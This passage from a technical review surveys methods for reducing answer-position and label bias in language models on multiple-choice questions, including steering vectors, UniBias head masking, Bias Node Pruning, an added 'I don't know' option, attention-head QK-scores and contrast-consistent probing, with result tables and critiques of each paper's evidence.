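Recent studies of related biases avoid the sign problem by using averages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied models that read several conflicting pieces of evidence and rely too heavily on the first. They recorded the last token's hidden state when the model read each piece alone, and averaged these states to get a neutral centre. They also recorded the state when the model read all the pieces together. The steering vector runs from the average combined state to the average neutral centre, so it needs no labels and its definition fixes its sign.

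With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts between claims from different dates, and from 24.8% to 37.0% on conflicts that require several steps of reasoning. The share of the model's statements that the evidence supported fell from 53.7% to 49.0% on the first type of conflict and from 61.6% to 59.4% on the second. The accuracy gain may not come only from removing order bias. Prompts with several pieces of evidence are also longer than prompts with one, and contain a conflict, so the vector captures these differences too.

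The amount of order bias left to correct depends on the task. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. In English, accuracy changed by 2.1 to 6.8 points, depending on the model.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and the harm of steering separately in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until the prompt included a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong option. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average hidden state when it followed the cue and when it did not. They did not study position bias.

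In five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, subtracting the vector restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the cue had misled the model. A random vector of the same strength restored fewer than 5%. When Gupta and colleagues removed the cues but kept steering, the models got 94% to 98% of the questions right, compared with 99% under the random vector. An average like those in the SteerFair tables would not show these losses if steering corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

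### Steering where a model puts the correct answer

When models write multiple-choice questions, they don't spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A and Gemini models at B or C, while nearly all the models tested underused D. Without the letters, most models put the correct answer first more often.

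The model seems to represent the position of the correct answer before it writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the question text alone, and the probes predicted this position better than chance. To test whether these states influence the position, they took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had put the correct answer at A and tried to move the answer to B. They subtracted the average hidden state for questions with the answer at A from the average for questions with the answer at B. They added the resulting vector at the second-to-last token of the question, and the model then wrote the options.

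Steering at layer 13 with the highest strength changed the answer from A to B in 22.2% of questions. Random vectors of the same length did so in about 8% to 10%, so more than a third of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Between layers 11 and 14, the best settings moved up to 16% of answers to B, but also moved 3% to 6% to C or D. Steering at the final token of the question worked less well, perhaps because that token is usually a question mark.

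Steering sometimes changed more than the position. In the mildest cases, the model wrote the same question and put the correct option at B. In others, it wrote a different question:

| Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|
| Asks for the world's largest desert; answer: Sahara Desert, at A | Asks for the largest continent; answer: Asia, at B |
| Asks how cells become specialised; answer: differentiation, at A | Asks how cells divide and form new tissues; answer: proliferation or another process, with B marked correct |
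| Asks for the world's largest island; answer: Greenland, at A | Asks the same question, but all four options are oceans; B marked correct |
| Asks for the heat released when a substance melts; "heat of fusion" at A marked correct | Question and options unchanged; "latent heat" at B marked correct |

In the question about cells, the option at B was "proliferation", which fits the new wording, so the question is still usable. The island and melting questions are unusable because the option marked correct is wrong. Steering also produced some nonsensical characters. Tang and colleagues give these cases as examples and do not report how common each kind is. Their figure of 22.2% counts any move from A to B, including moves that make the question unusable.

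This task has easier remedies. When Tang and colleagues asked models to spread correct answers roughly evenly across positions, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro came close on questions about news articles, and Gemini-3-Pro also came close on questions about images, but smaller models still did poorly. A program could also shuffle the options after the model has written them, which would balance the positions without changing the content.

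## Removing the model parts that favour a label

Steering leaves a model's components in place and counteracts their combined effect. If a few attention heads or feed-forward weights cause the bias, a developer could switch those off instead. Finding them requires measuring how much each component favours each letter.

### What one component adds to each letter

Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and the model computes each token's logit from the final sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output, the logit of "A" is

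z_A = c_1 · e_A + c_2 · e_A + …,

where c_1, c_2 and so on are the vectors that the components added at the last token, and e_A is the output layer's vector for the token "A". Each term is one component's direct contribution to "A". It leaves out indirect effects, since a head can also influence the answer by changing what later layers do.

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum, m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …. The coefficients m_i depend on the prompt, but the vectors v_i are fixed in the model's weights, so researchers can calculate whether v_i favours "A" without running the model on any question.

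A component can raise the logit for "A" without being biased. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that some attention heads affect particular letters, and such a head may help the model answer correctly. Suppose one head adds about 2 to the logit for "A" on every question, while another adds 3 only when A is correct. Both raise the logit on average, but only the first raises it whether or not A is correct.

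### How UniBias finds and masks biased components

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, used this projection to look for sources of bias in Llama-2 7B. They added up the scores that feed-forward vectors give each label, counting only vectors for which a label ranked among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. In sentiment classification, "positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model chose it more often. Among the answer letters, the totals favoured "A". However, the totals leave out the vectors' coefficients, so a vector that the model rarely activates counts as much as one it uses constantly.

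They also found an attention head that favoured the first option on ARC-Challenge questions, regardless of which option was correct or how they ordered the options. Llama-2 7B therefore seems to have a label bias in its feed-forward layers and a position bias in at least one head, both of which favour A when it is listed first, as it usually is.

UniBias flags a component that meets three conditions on a small set of questions:

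- Its contributions to all the labels have a high sum, which suggests that it takes part in choosing a label.
- Its contributions favour some labels over others.
- Its contributions barely change from question to question. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The last condition should keep a head from being removed if it raises "A" only when A is correct. The first condition can miss a biased component. For example, a component that adds 3 logits to "A" and subtracts 1 from each of "B", "C" and "D" has a sum of zero. The formula printed for the second condition adds signed deviations from the mean, which always sum to zero, so the working version presumably uses their absolute values.

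UniBias then sets the outputs of the flagged heads and the flagged feed-forward coefficients to zero, which adds no computation when the model answers. To set the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues try many combinations and keep the one that gives the most even average logits across the labels. They use 20 labeled examples per class, or 80 for four options, and need the labels only to represent every class equally. On balanced datasets, about twice as many unlabeled examples worked equally well.

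### What UniBias improves

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on 12 datasets, with one worked example per class in the prompt. They compared it with three methods that correct the output probabilities. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the datasets and the average over all 12. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect, SST-2 is a sentiment task, and TREC sorts questions by type.

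| Dataset | 7B, unmodified | 7B, best output correction | 7B, UniBias | 13B, unmodified | 13B, best output correction | 13B, UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.90 | 53.10 | 53.10 | 66.54 | 64.88 | 66.81 |
| MMLU | 41.73 | 43.72 | 44.83 | 53.53 | 51.81 | 53.55 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 67.80 | 69.00 | 67.50 | 76.80 | 83.20 |
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.15 | 94.54 | 93.90 | 95.37 | 95.46 |
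| TREC | 72.92 | 77.16 | 80.80 | 74.70 | 83.80 | 81.25 |
| Average of 12 | 67.07 | 68.70 | 70.46 | 72.54 | 73.06 | 75.51 |

UniBias raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, but by much less on the two lettered exams. On the 13B model, the gains were 0.27 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.02 on MMLU. Zhou and colleagues did not report a flip rate or a spread across letters, so we cannot tell from these results how far selection bias fell. UniBias did make accuracy less sensitive to changes in the worked examples, their order or the prompt format. Such changes shifted accuracy by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 with it.

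In the 7B model, most of the gain on lettered questions came from masking attention heads. Masking only heads gave 44.67% on MMLU, close to the full method, while masking only feed-forward vectors gave 42.62%. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the options. One biased head, number 29 in layer 16, attends mostly to the last worked example, so masking it reduces a preference for that example's label. But Zhou and colleagues report that UniBias also helped on MMLU without worked examples, and this head cannot explain that improvement.

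Some attention heads appeared biased on several tasks. Masking the same eight heads for six datasets raised average accuracy from 70.84% to 73.98%. Selecting components separately for each task with UniBias raised it to 74.84%. The fixed mask therefore kept most of the improvement, at least for classification.

### Cutting weights in the output layer

Bias Node Pruning (BNP), by Choi and colleagues, changes only the matrix W that turns the final hidden state into logits. They first ask each calibration question with its options in every order. They then subtract the average hidden state for the orders the model got right from the average for those it got wrong:

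b_question = mean(h_wrong) − mean(h_right).

The bias vector b is an average over 32 questions. With four options, computing it takes at least 768 passes through the model and requires knowing the correct answers.

The method uses only questions that the model answers correctly in at least half of the option orders and at most two-thirds. For four options, that means 12 to 16 of the 24 orders. If the model always answers "D" to a question, it is right in only 6 orders, so the method leaves out the clearest cases of bias. The difference can still reflect a preference for D, because "D" will be more common among the wrong answers than among the right ones. It can also reflect anything else that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, such as uncertainty.

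The vector b was longest in the final layers, so Choi and colleagues focused on the output matrix. Its length is weak evidence that the bias arises there, since hidden states and the differences between them generally grow through the layers.

Each row of W corresponds to one coordinate of the hidden state. BNP gives row i the score

s_i = Σ_j b_i W_ij,

where j runs over every token in the vocabulary, and sets the k rows with the highest scores to zero. The introduction gives the share of weights removed as 0.002%, but an appendix gives about 0.05% for Llama-3. The second figure fits the method, because 32 rows with one weight for each of Llama-3's 128,256 tokens contain about 4.1 million of its 8 billion weights.

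Summing over the whole vocabulary makes this a poor measure of bias between letters. Suppose one coordinate of b adds 0.1 to the logit of every token, and another adds 2 to "A" and subtracts 2 from "B". The first scores about 12,826 and the second scores zero, so BNP cuts the first, even though adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Real rows will mix both kinds of effect, which may be why the method works. A score based only on the letters' logits would target the bias more directly.

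### Results for pruning and for an extra option

Choi and colleagues pair BNP with Auxiliary Option Injection (AOI), which adds "I don't know" to the end of the list of answer options. The evaluator ignores this option and takes the most probable of the others. AOI needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then CKLD, which is lower when the letters the model picks are distributed more like the correct answers' letters. They pruned 32 rows in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and 128 in Bloomz-7b1. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

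| Model, benchmark | Unmodified | BNP | AOI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ARC-Challenge | 52.3 / 0.494 | 56.7 / 0.302 | 60.7 / 0.231 | 65.3 / 0.124 |
| Llama-3, MMLU-Redux | 41.8 / 0.589 | 43.1 / 0.501 | 47.3 / 0.321 | 48.3 / 0.288 |
| Llama-3, CommonsenseQA | 65.4 / 0.095 | 66.6 / 0.074 | 67.4 / 0.065 | 68.1 / 0.049 |
| Bloomz, ARC-Challenge | 43.9 / 0.283 | 46.8 / 0.191 | 48.9 / 0.147 | 48.8 / 0.088 |
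| Bloomz, MMLU-Redux | 28.0 / 0.661 | 31.0 / 0.326 | 29.5 / 0.456 | 32.0 / 0.205 |
| Bloomz, CommonsenseQA | 58.5 / 0.136 | 61.4 / 0.083 | 64.2 / 0.060 | 64.9 / 0.052 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 / 0.040 | 67.2 / 0.040 | 69.8 / 0.019 | 69.5 / 0.019 |
| Mistral, MMLU-Redux | 46.4 / 0.186 | 46.4 / 0.186 | 48.6 / 0.139 | 48.6 / 0.140 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 63.6 / 0.042 | 63.7 / 0.041 | 66.8 / 0.016 | 66.8 / 0.016 |

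Pruning helped Llama-3 and Bloomz but did almost nothing for Mistral. The extra option raised accuracy more than pruning did in eight of the nine rows, although it only changes the prompt. The headline improvement of 24.9% is relative and corresponds to the 13 points Llama-3 gained on ARC-Challenge from both methods together.

Much of that gain disappears when the model doesn't have to answer with its first token. Unmodified Llama-3 scored higher on all three benchmarks when it wrote out its answer than it did with both methods and a first-token answer, and its CKLD was lower. With step-by-step reasoning, the two methods added 3.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.2 on MMLU-Redux and 0.6 on CommonsenseQA. The other two models did worse on ARC-Challenge when they wrote out their answers, so this is not a general substitute for the two methods.

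### Why an extra option might help

The idea for AOI came from surveys of people, where offering "I don't know" as an answer can improve the data. Choi and colleagues had also found that models favoured certain letters more strongly on questions they got wrong, and reasoned that an unsure model might do better if it could express its uncertainty. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses extra options for a similar purpose and calls them "uncertainty sinks".

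Taking probability from the other options cannot alone change which of them is most likely, because the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B" depends only on the difference between their logits. The "I don't know" option that AOI adds must therefore also change that difference, for example because attention heads now attend to a longer list. It could also draw an existing bias to itself, since Llama-3 favours D, which is normally last, and AOI puts the new option last.

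Tests with other arrangements of "I don't know" options don't settle whether these options help by letting the model express uncertainty or by shielding the real options from a preference for the end of the list. Adding four identical "I don't know" options raised Llama-3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 72.4%. This fits the shielding explanation, since one should be enough to express uncertainty. But accuracy was still 67.9% with a single "I don't know" at A, which leaves a real option in last place. For Bloomz, which favours A, placing "I don't know" at A lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 58.5% to 48.5%.

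The wording of the extra option also affects accuracy. "I don't know" worked better than "None of the above" for all three models on MMLU-Redux. With "I know the answer", Mistral's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 9.7%. Always choosing one of the four real letters would have scored over 20%, so the evaluation probably counted choices of the extra option as wrong here. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, uses the extra option to decide when to stop selecting answers. In that setting, "None of the above" gave more exactly correct sets than "I don't know" for all three models tested.

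Choi and colleagues tested AOI on the closed models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, reading each model's choice from its written reply. AOI raised Haiku's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 36.4% to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it slightly on MMLU-Redux. Sonnet's accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

### Removal compared with steering

A steering vector's strength is adjustable, but masking a head or pruning a row removes its contribution entirely. This difference is small if the components UniBias masks add nearly the same vector on every question, because masking them is then similar to subtracting a fixed steering vector. The direct effect is also similar to prior correction, since subtracting a fixed amount from a letter's logit is the same as dividing its probability by a fixed factor. UniBias can do more than prior correction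 only through the masked components' effects on later layers, or when their output varies between questions.

Choi and colleagues describe the biased output as (u + b)W, where u is the hidden state an unbiased model would have, b is the bias and W is the output matrix. If that were accurate, subtracting b would remove the bias completely, which would be equivalent to dividing the answer probabilities by a fixed prior. Bias Node Pruning (BNP) instead deletes whole coordinates of the hidden state, with no safeguard for whatever u stores in them. They did not compare BNP with PriDe, which makes the simpler correction directly, or with pruning random rows of W.

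The researchers tested whether pruning damages other abilities. The table shows Llama-3's results on news summarization and sentiment classification. ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

| Rows pruned | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 22.0% |
| 8 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 22.7% |
| 16 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 20.2% |
| 32 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 20.6% |

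Pruning 32 rows, the number used in the main experiments, lowered ROUGE-L by about 17% and ROUGE-1 by about 19%, though Choi and colleagues call the decline slight. Pruning 8 rows did little harm, and they report that it still improved multiple-choice results. A developer could also keep both versions of W and use the pruned one only for multiple-choice questions. The sentiment scores are too low even before pruning to be very informative.

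Masking heads carries a different risk, because the model relies heavily on a few heads to choose an answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend from the last token mainly to the line breaks after the options, and then write which option the model has chosen. A biased head and a useful one can also be in the same layer, as heads 29 and 19 are in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B. Head 19 usually attended more to the worked example whose label matched the right answer, and using this pattern alone classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

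Both approaches depend on their calibration data. BNP transferred well between benchmarks, and a bias vector from ARC-Challenge reduced Llama-3's CKLD on CommonsenseQA by 36%, compared with 22% for CommonsenseQA's own vector. This could mean the vector captures a general bias. But BNP may also select similar rows from quite different vectors, because each row's sum of weights is the same for every dataset. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025), which concerns social bias, found that pruning worked best when tailored to a particular context and worked only partly when meant to be general.

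### UniBias on newer models

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* uses UniBias and PriDe as baselines for a training method. The evaluation used all 24 orders of each question's options. Consistency is the average share of orders in which the model chose the option content it chose most often. Each cell gives accuracy, then consistency, in percent. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU.

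| Model, benchmark | Unmodified | UniBias | PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0 / 82.5 | 80.4 / 90.0 | 79.1 / 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3 / 40.0 | 32.3 / 56.1 | 31.0 / 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 54.2 / 68.9 | 61.1 / 76.5 | 59.7 / 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 / 94.7 | 89.9 / 94.1 | 91.2 / 94.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 32.5 / 48.2 | 34.6 / 54.3 | 34.4 / 56.9 |
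| Qwen3-8B, TinyMMLU | 67.4 / 79.6 | 71.3 / 81.0 | 68.9 / 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 94.5 / 97.2 | 94.5 / 95.8 | 95.5 / 97.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4 / 59.9 | 46.9 / 68.9 | 49.7 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5 / 86.0 | 81.0 / 89.3 | 79.9 / 84.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, UniBias beat PriDe on both measures in all three tests. Its gains in consistency on ARC-Challenge and TinyMMLU are the best evidence that masking components can make answers depend less on order where prior correction barely helps. But on the Qwen3 models, PriDe was more consistent in four of six tests. UniBias also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6% on RewardBench, where the model has to choose the better of two replies.

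Ok and colleagues mention both BNP and UniBias but compared only corrections to the output. Because CKLD cannot detect flips, it is unclear whether BNP reduces the flip rate.

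## Reading the answer from hidden states instead of the label

Steering and pruning are meant to make a model output the right letter, but an evaluator could instead ignore the letter, rank the options by their hidden states, and take the highest. This could work if the model represents the best option correctly and goes wrong only when it names the label. Wong and colleagues' probes could identify the winning option before they could identify its letter, which suggests that such a ranking exists. Reading the ranking takes one pass and leaves the model unchanged, but it requires access to activations.

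### Scoring options with one attention head

*Listening to the Wise Few*, by Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, ranks answer options with the query and key vectors of a single attention head. Its current version covers 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The method needs one token to stand for each option. A label such as "B" comes before its option's text, so its hidden state can't reflect that text, but the hidden state at the line break after the option can. The tokens that worked best were the line break and the full stop just before it. The label was almost useless without worked examples, and averaging over all the option's tokens also worked poorly.

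Let N be the last token of the prompt and t_i the line break after option i. The query-key score, or QK-score, is the dot product of the head's query at N and its key at t_i:

S_i = q_N · k_(t_i).

The evaluator picks the option with the highest score, whatever letter the model outputs. In the example below, the query is (2, 1). Real attention heads use many more coordinates, often 128.

| Option | Key | Score |
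|---|---|---|
| A. zinc | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 |
| B. mercury | (1, 1) | 3.0 |
| C. iron | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| D. copper | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |

Before such a head compares these vectors, most current models rotate pairs of their coordinates by angles that depend on each token's position, so the product also depends on the distance between tokens. Suppose this rotation turned mercury's key 90 degrees relative to the query, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and left copper's key unchanged. Mercury's score would fall to −1, and copper would score higher. The QK-score uses the vectors before rotation, which removes this direct effect of distance. Some position information remains because earlier layers used rotated vectors to build the hidden states.

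Removing the rotation made little difference on real questions, although Tulchinskii and colleagues call it critical to how these heads behave. On Llama-3.1-8B without worked examples, the QK-score's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 3.9 points above that of ordinary attention weights.

### What the score gains

The tests used about 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU, CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag and HaluDialogue (choosing the next reply in a conversation). Each question had four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. For each dataset, Tulchinskii and colleagues used 5% of the questions to find the most accurate attention head, then tested it on the rest.

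Each cell gives the accuracy of the model's most probable letter, then that of the QK-score, in percent, without worked examples.

| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 / 61.0 | 54.9 / 70.6 | 33.5 / 60.9 | 46.6 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.9 / 75.9 | 88.9 / 91.3 | 69.5 / 85.2 | 18.9 / 68.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.2 / 77.9 | 91.6 / 94.1 | 86.8 / 86.3 | 68.8 / 76.7 |
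| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 / 64.9 | 87.2 / 90.9 | 68.4 / 71.5 | 55.8 / 64.9 |

The largest gain was 49.8 points, for Llama-3.1-70B, which started at 18.9% accuracy. Always choosing the same real letter would have scored 25%, so the model was probably often picking one of the two extra options, and some of the gain comes from no longer picking them.

To test sensitivity to order, Tulchinskii and colleagues shuffled the option texts and counted the questions answered correctly both times. On MMLU, the share of correct answers lost after shuffling was about the same for both readouts, with the QK-score's share lower in four of eight Llama models and higher in the other four. On HellaSwag, the QK-score's share was lower in seven of the eight, and for Llama-3-8B it was 17% rather than 53%. The procedure could select a different head after the shuffle, so these figures don't show how stable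 any one head is.

PriDe, which needs only output probabilities, did about as well as the QK-score on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8% to 63.0%, compared with 63.4% for the QK-score, and the two methods were within 1.3 points on the other datasets. For this model, most of the information the QK-score recovered had reached the output, where a preference for certain letters outweighed it. On Llama-2-7B, PriDe did worse than no correction, scoring 15.5% on MMLU, compared with 26.7% for the model's uncorrected letter choice and 33.6% for the QK-score. Dividing by a prior favours letters the model rarely picks, so PriDe may have been choosing the extra options.

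The QK-score's advantage over the model's chosen letters also shrinks when the model is more familiar with the format. With five worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B's letters were more accurate than the QK-score on MMLU and CosmosQA. After fine-tuning on each dataset, Llama-2-7B's letters were more accurate on three of the four datasets when the prompt had no worked examples. Another method avoids letters by computing the probability of each option's text separately, with no list of options in the prompt. In a four-option comparison on HellaSwag, this method scored 52% and the QK-score 38%.

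### Whether the head holds a hidden answer

Tulchinskii and colleagues call the useful heads select-and-copy heads, because they seem to select an option by its content and copy information about it to the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the consistently accurate ones are in layers 12 to 21 of 32. Setting the outputs of all the above-chance heads to zero reduced that model's accuracy nearly to chance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing the same number of random heads sometimes reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the evidence that select-and-copy heads have a special role is weaker for those two models.

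Using a head's answer instead of the model's letter corrects some errors but causes others, which suggests that the head doesn't simply hold the correct answer that the model failed to output. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the head was right and the letter wrong on 8.0% of MMLU questions, while the letter was right and the head wrong on 6.1%. On CosmosQA, the difference was larger, at 8.6% and 2.6%.

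When the same model answered correctly, most heads in the late layers picked the right option. When it answered incorrectly, no option won more than about half of the heads in the last third of the network, although one well-chosen head could still pick the right one. The errors seem to occur because the model fails to settle on an answer, not because later layers overwrite a correct choice.

Some of the best heads were also biased on MMLU, favouring the same letters as the model. The best Llama-2-7B heads became less accurate with unusual label symbols, although Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the heads as unaffected by the choice of symbols. The best Llama-3-8B heads were much more stable.

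Choosing the head normally requires an answer key, which in this case covered about 500 questions per dataset. One substitute is to generate easy questions that ask which option matches a given word, then average the heads that do best on them. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.7% on MMLU, close to the 63.4% from the head chosen with labels, but only 49.1% on HellaSwag.

A second substitute, HeadScore, needs unlabeled questions only:

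HeadScore = (average attention on the options' line breaks) × (share of questions on which the head's top option is not its usual one).

A head that always prefers the last option scores zero, but one that attends to options at random can score well, and some high-scoring heads were inaccurate. The top-scoring head, however, was consistently accurate in the three models for which the paper shows rankings on real datasets.

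### Finding a direction without an answer key

An older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logic instead of labels. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates a statement from its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes a method that completes each yes-or-no question both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the hidden state of each version. The method then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. This removes the answer word's own contribution, much as prior correction removes a general preference for a letter.

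A linear probe then turns each state into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. The probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

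CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own outputs averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction that balanced the two answers, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When wrongly answered questions were put before the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall. Burns and colleagues still needed labels to choose which end of the direction means "true".

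### From yes or no to a ranking

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends CCS to ranking the items in a list. The simplest version turns each pair of items into a question, such as "Is Canada larger than China?", completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and applies the CCS loss. Every pair needs its own prompts, so the number of prompts grows with the square of the number of items.

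The versions that need less computation describe each item in its own prompt, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. They then use the model's hidden state x for that prompt to compute a score s = σ(θ · x + b), where σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Because the items never appear together in a list, their order can't affect the scores, but the model also never compares them directly.

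MarginCCR trains the probe on pairs. For items A and B and a margin m, its loss is

min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) ),

which simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|). With the paper's margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1, and scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give zero. The loss therefore asks only that items lie apart, in either order.

TripletCCR compares the distances from a third item, C, to the other two, A and B. Its main term simplifies to max(0, m − |d(C, A) − d(C, B)|), where d is the distance between two scores. This term pushes C to be clearly closer to one item than to the other.

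OrdRegCCR considers the whole list at once and gives each item K scores, one for each place. Third place out of four, for example, corresponds to 1, 1, 1, 0. If four items all have different ranks, their first scores add up to 4, their second scores to 3, their third to 2 and their fourth to 1. The loss is lower when the scores match these totals and when each score is close to 0 or 1. The printed formula adds signed differences from the totals, so giving every item all 1s would minimize that part of the loss. The working version presumably uses absolute or squared differences.

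Stoehr and colleagues tested these methods on six sets of ranking tasks, such as ordering countries by size or product reviews by sentiment. The probes generally beat prompting on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and TripletCCR did best on average. The gap was smaller on MPT-7B, which is over 50 times larger, and they conclude only that probing does at least as well as prompting.

The scoring treats a ranking and its reverse as equally good. If each list can be reversed separately, as the description suggests, a random order of four items would get 69% of its pairs right on average. The comparison with prompting may still be fair, but choosing an answer also requires knowing which end of the ranking is the top.

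### What an unsupervised direction represents

None of these losses has a term for truth, size or sentiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is a serious problem for CCS. If h is any yes-or-no property of a question, with value 1 or 0, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives two probabilities that add up to 1, one of which is zero. The loss is therefore zero whatever h is.

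In a two-option question, h could be "the first option is longer". It could also be 1 for every question, in which case the probe would always pick the first option. Subtracting the averages prevents a linear probe from learning that constant solution, but the probe can still learn properties that vary between questions.

The proof shows that useless probes can be optimal, but training might not find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla-70B, CCS then predicted the sentiment no better than chance, and many of its 50 training runs identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, CCS learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

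Stoehr and colleagues reply that this problem affects their method less because they care mainly about accurate rankings, which they also tested on held-out tasks. This defence is reasonable when an answer key exists to check the rankings, but without one a user can't tell which property the probe has found.

Later work has not made CCS reliable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising activations within clusters to remove distracting features. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA even with the best layer and direction, while a newer label-free method scored 90.9%. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that many CCS directions that were at least 90% accurate on general questions asked alone did worse than chance on the same kind of question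 after a long conversation.

### How a probe can learn the position

Training with labels fixes the direction but introduces another shortcut. If 60% of the correct answers in the training set are at A, a probe that predicts the answer's position can reach 60% accuracy by always choosing A. The probe would then replace the model's selection bias with the imbalance in the benchmark's answer positions. The same could happen when choosing an attention head, although Tulchinskii and colleagues avoided it by using datasets whose correct answers were balanced across positions.

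The information needed for this shortcut is readily available. Tang and colleagues' probes for the correct answer's position still worked without the letters, though they were less accurate in several models. A benchmark's order can matter too, since Nowak and colleagues found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with its original order.

Training a probe on every cyclic ordering of the options prevents it from gaining accuracy by favoring a position, because each position is then correct equally often. An evaluator can check the trained probe with a test that Ovcharov applied to models. If a probe ignores content, its accuracy when the answer is at position j equals the rate at which it picks j. Those rates add up to 1, so the accuracies do too. Accuracies of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would therefore indicate pure position bias, while 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2.6, would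 show that the probe uses content.

A probe should also be compared with a baseline that doesn't use activations. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's observed choice reached a paired accuracy of 19.5% on a planning task, against 2.0% for the probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how well different signals separate right from wrong multiple-choice answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a Qwen model, output signals scored 0.822 and hidden states 0.829. Combining them raised the score only slightly, to 0.850.

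### Whether the ranking is the model's own answer

A probe trained on an answer key learns to use any information in the hidden state that helps predict the key, so its answer may differ from what the model would choose if the order of the options didn't bias it. Park and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the option the model actually picks. On TruthfulQA, the answer-key probe beat the model by 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 14.2 points for Qwen3-14B, so the gap persists in models from 2025.

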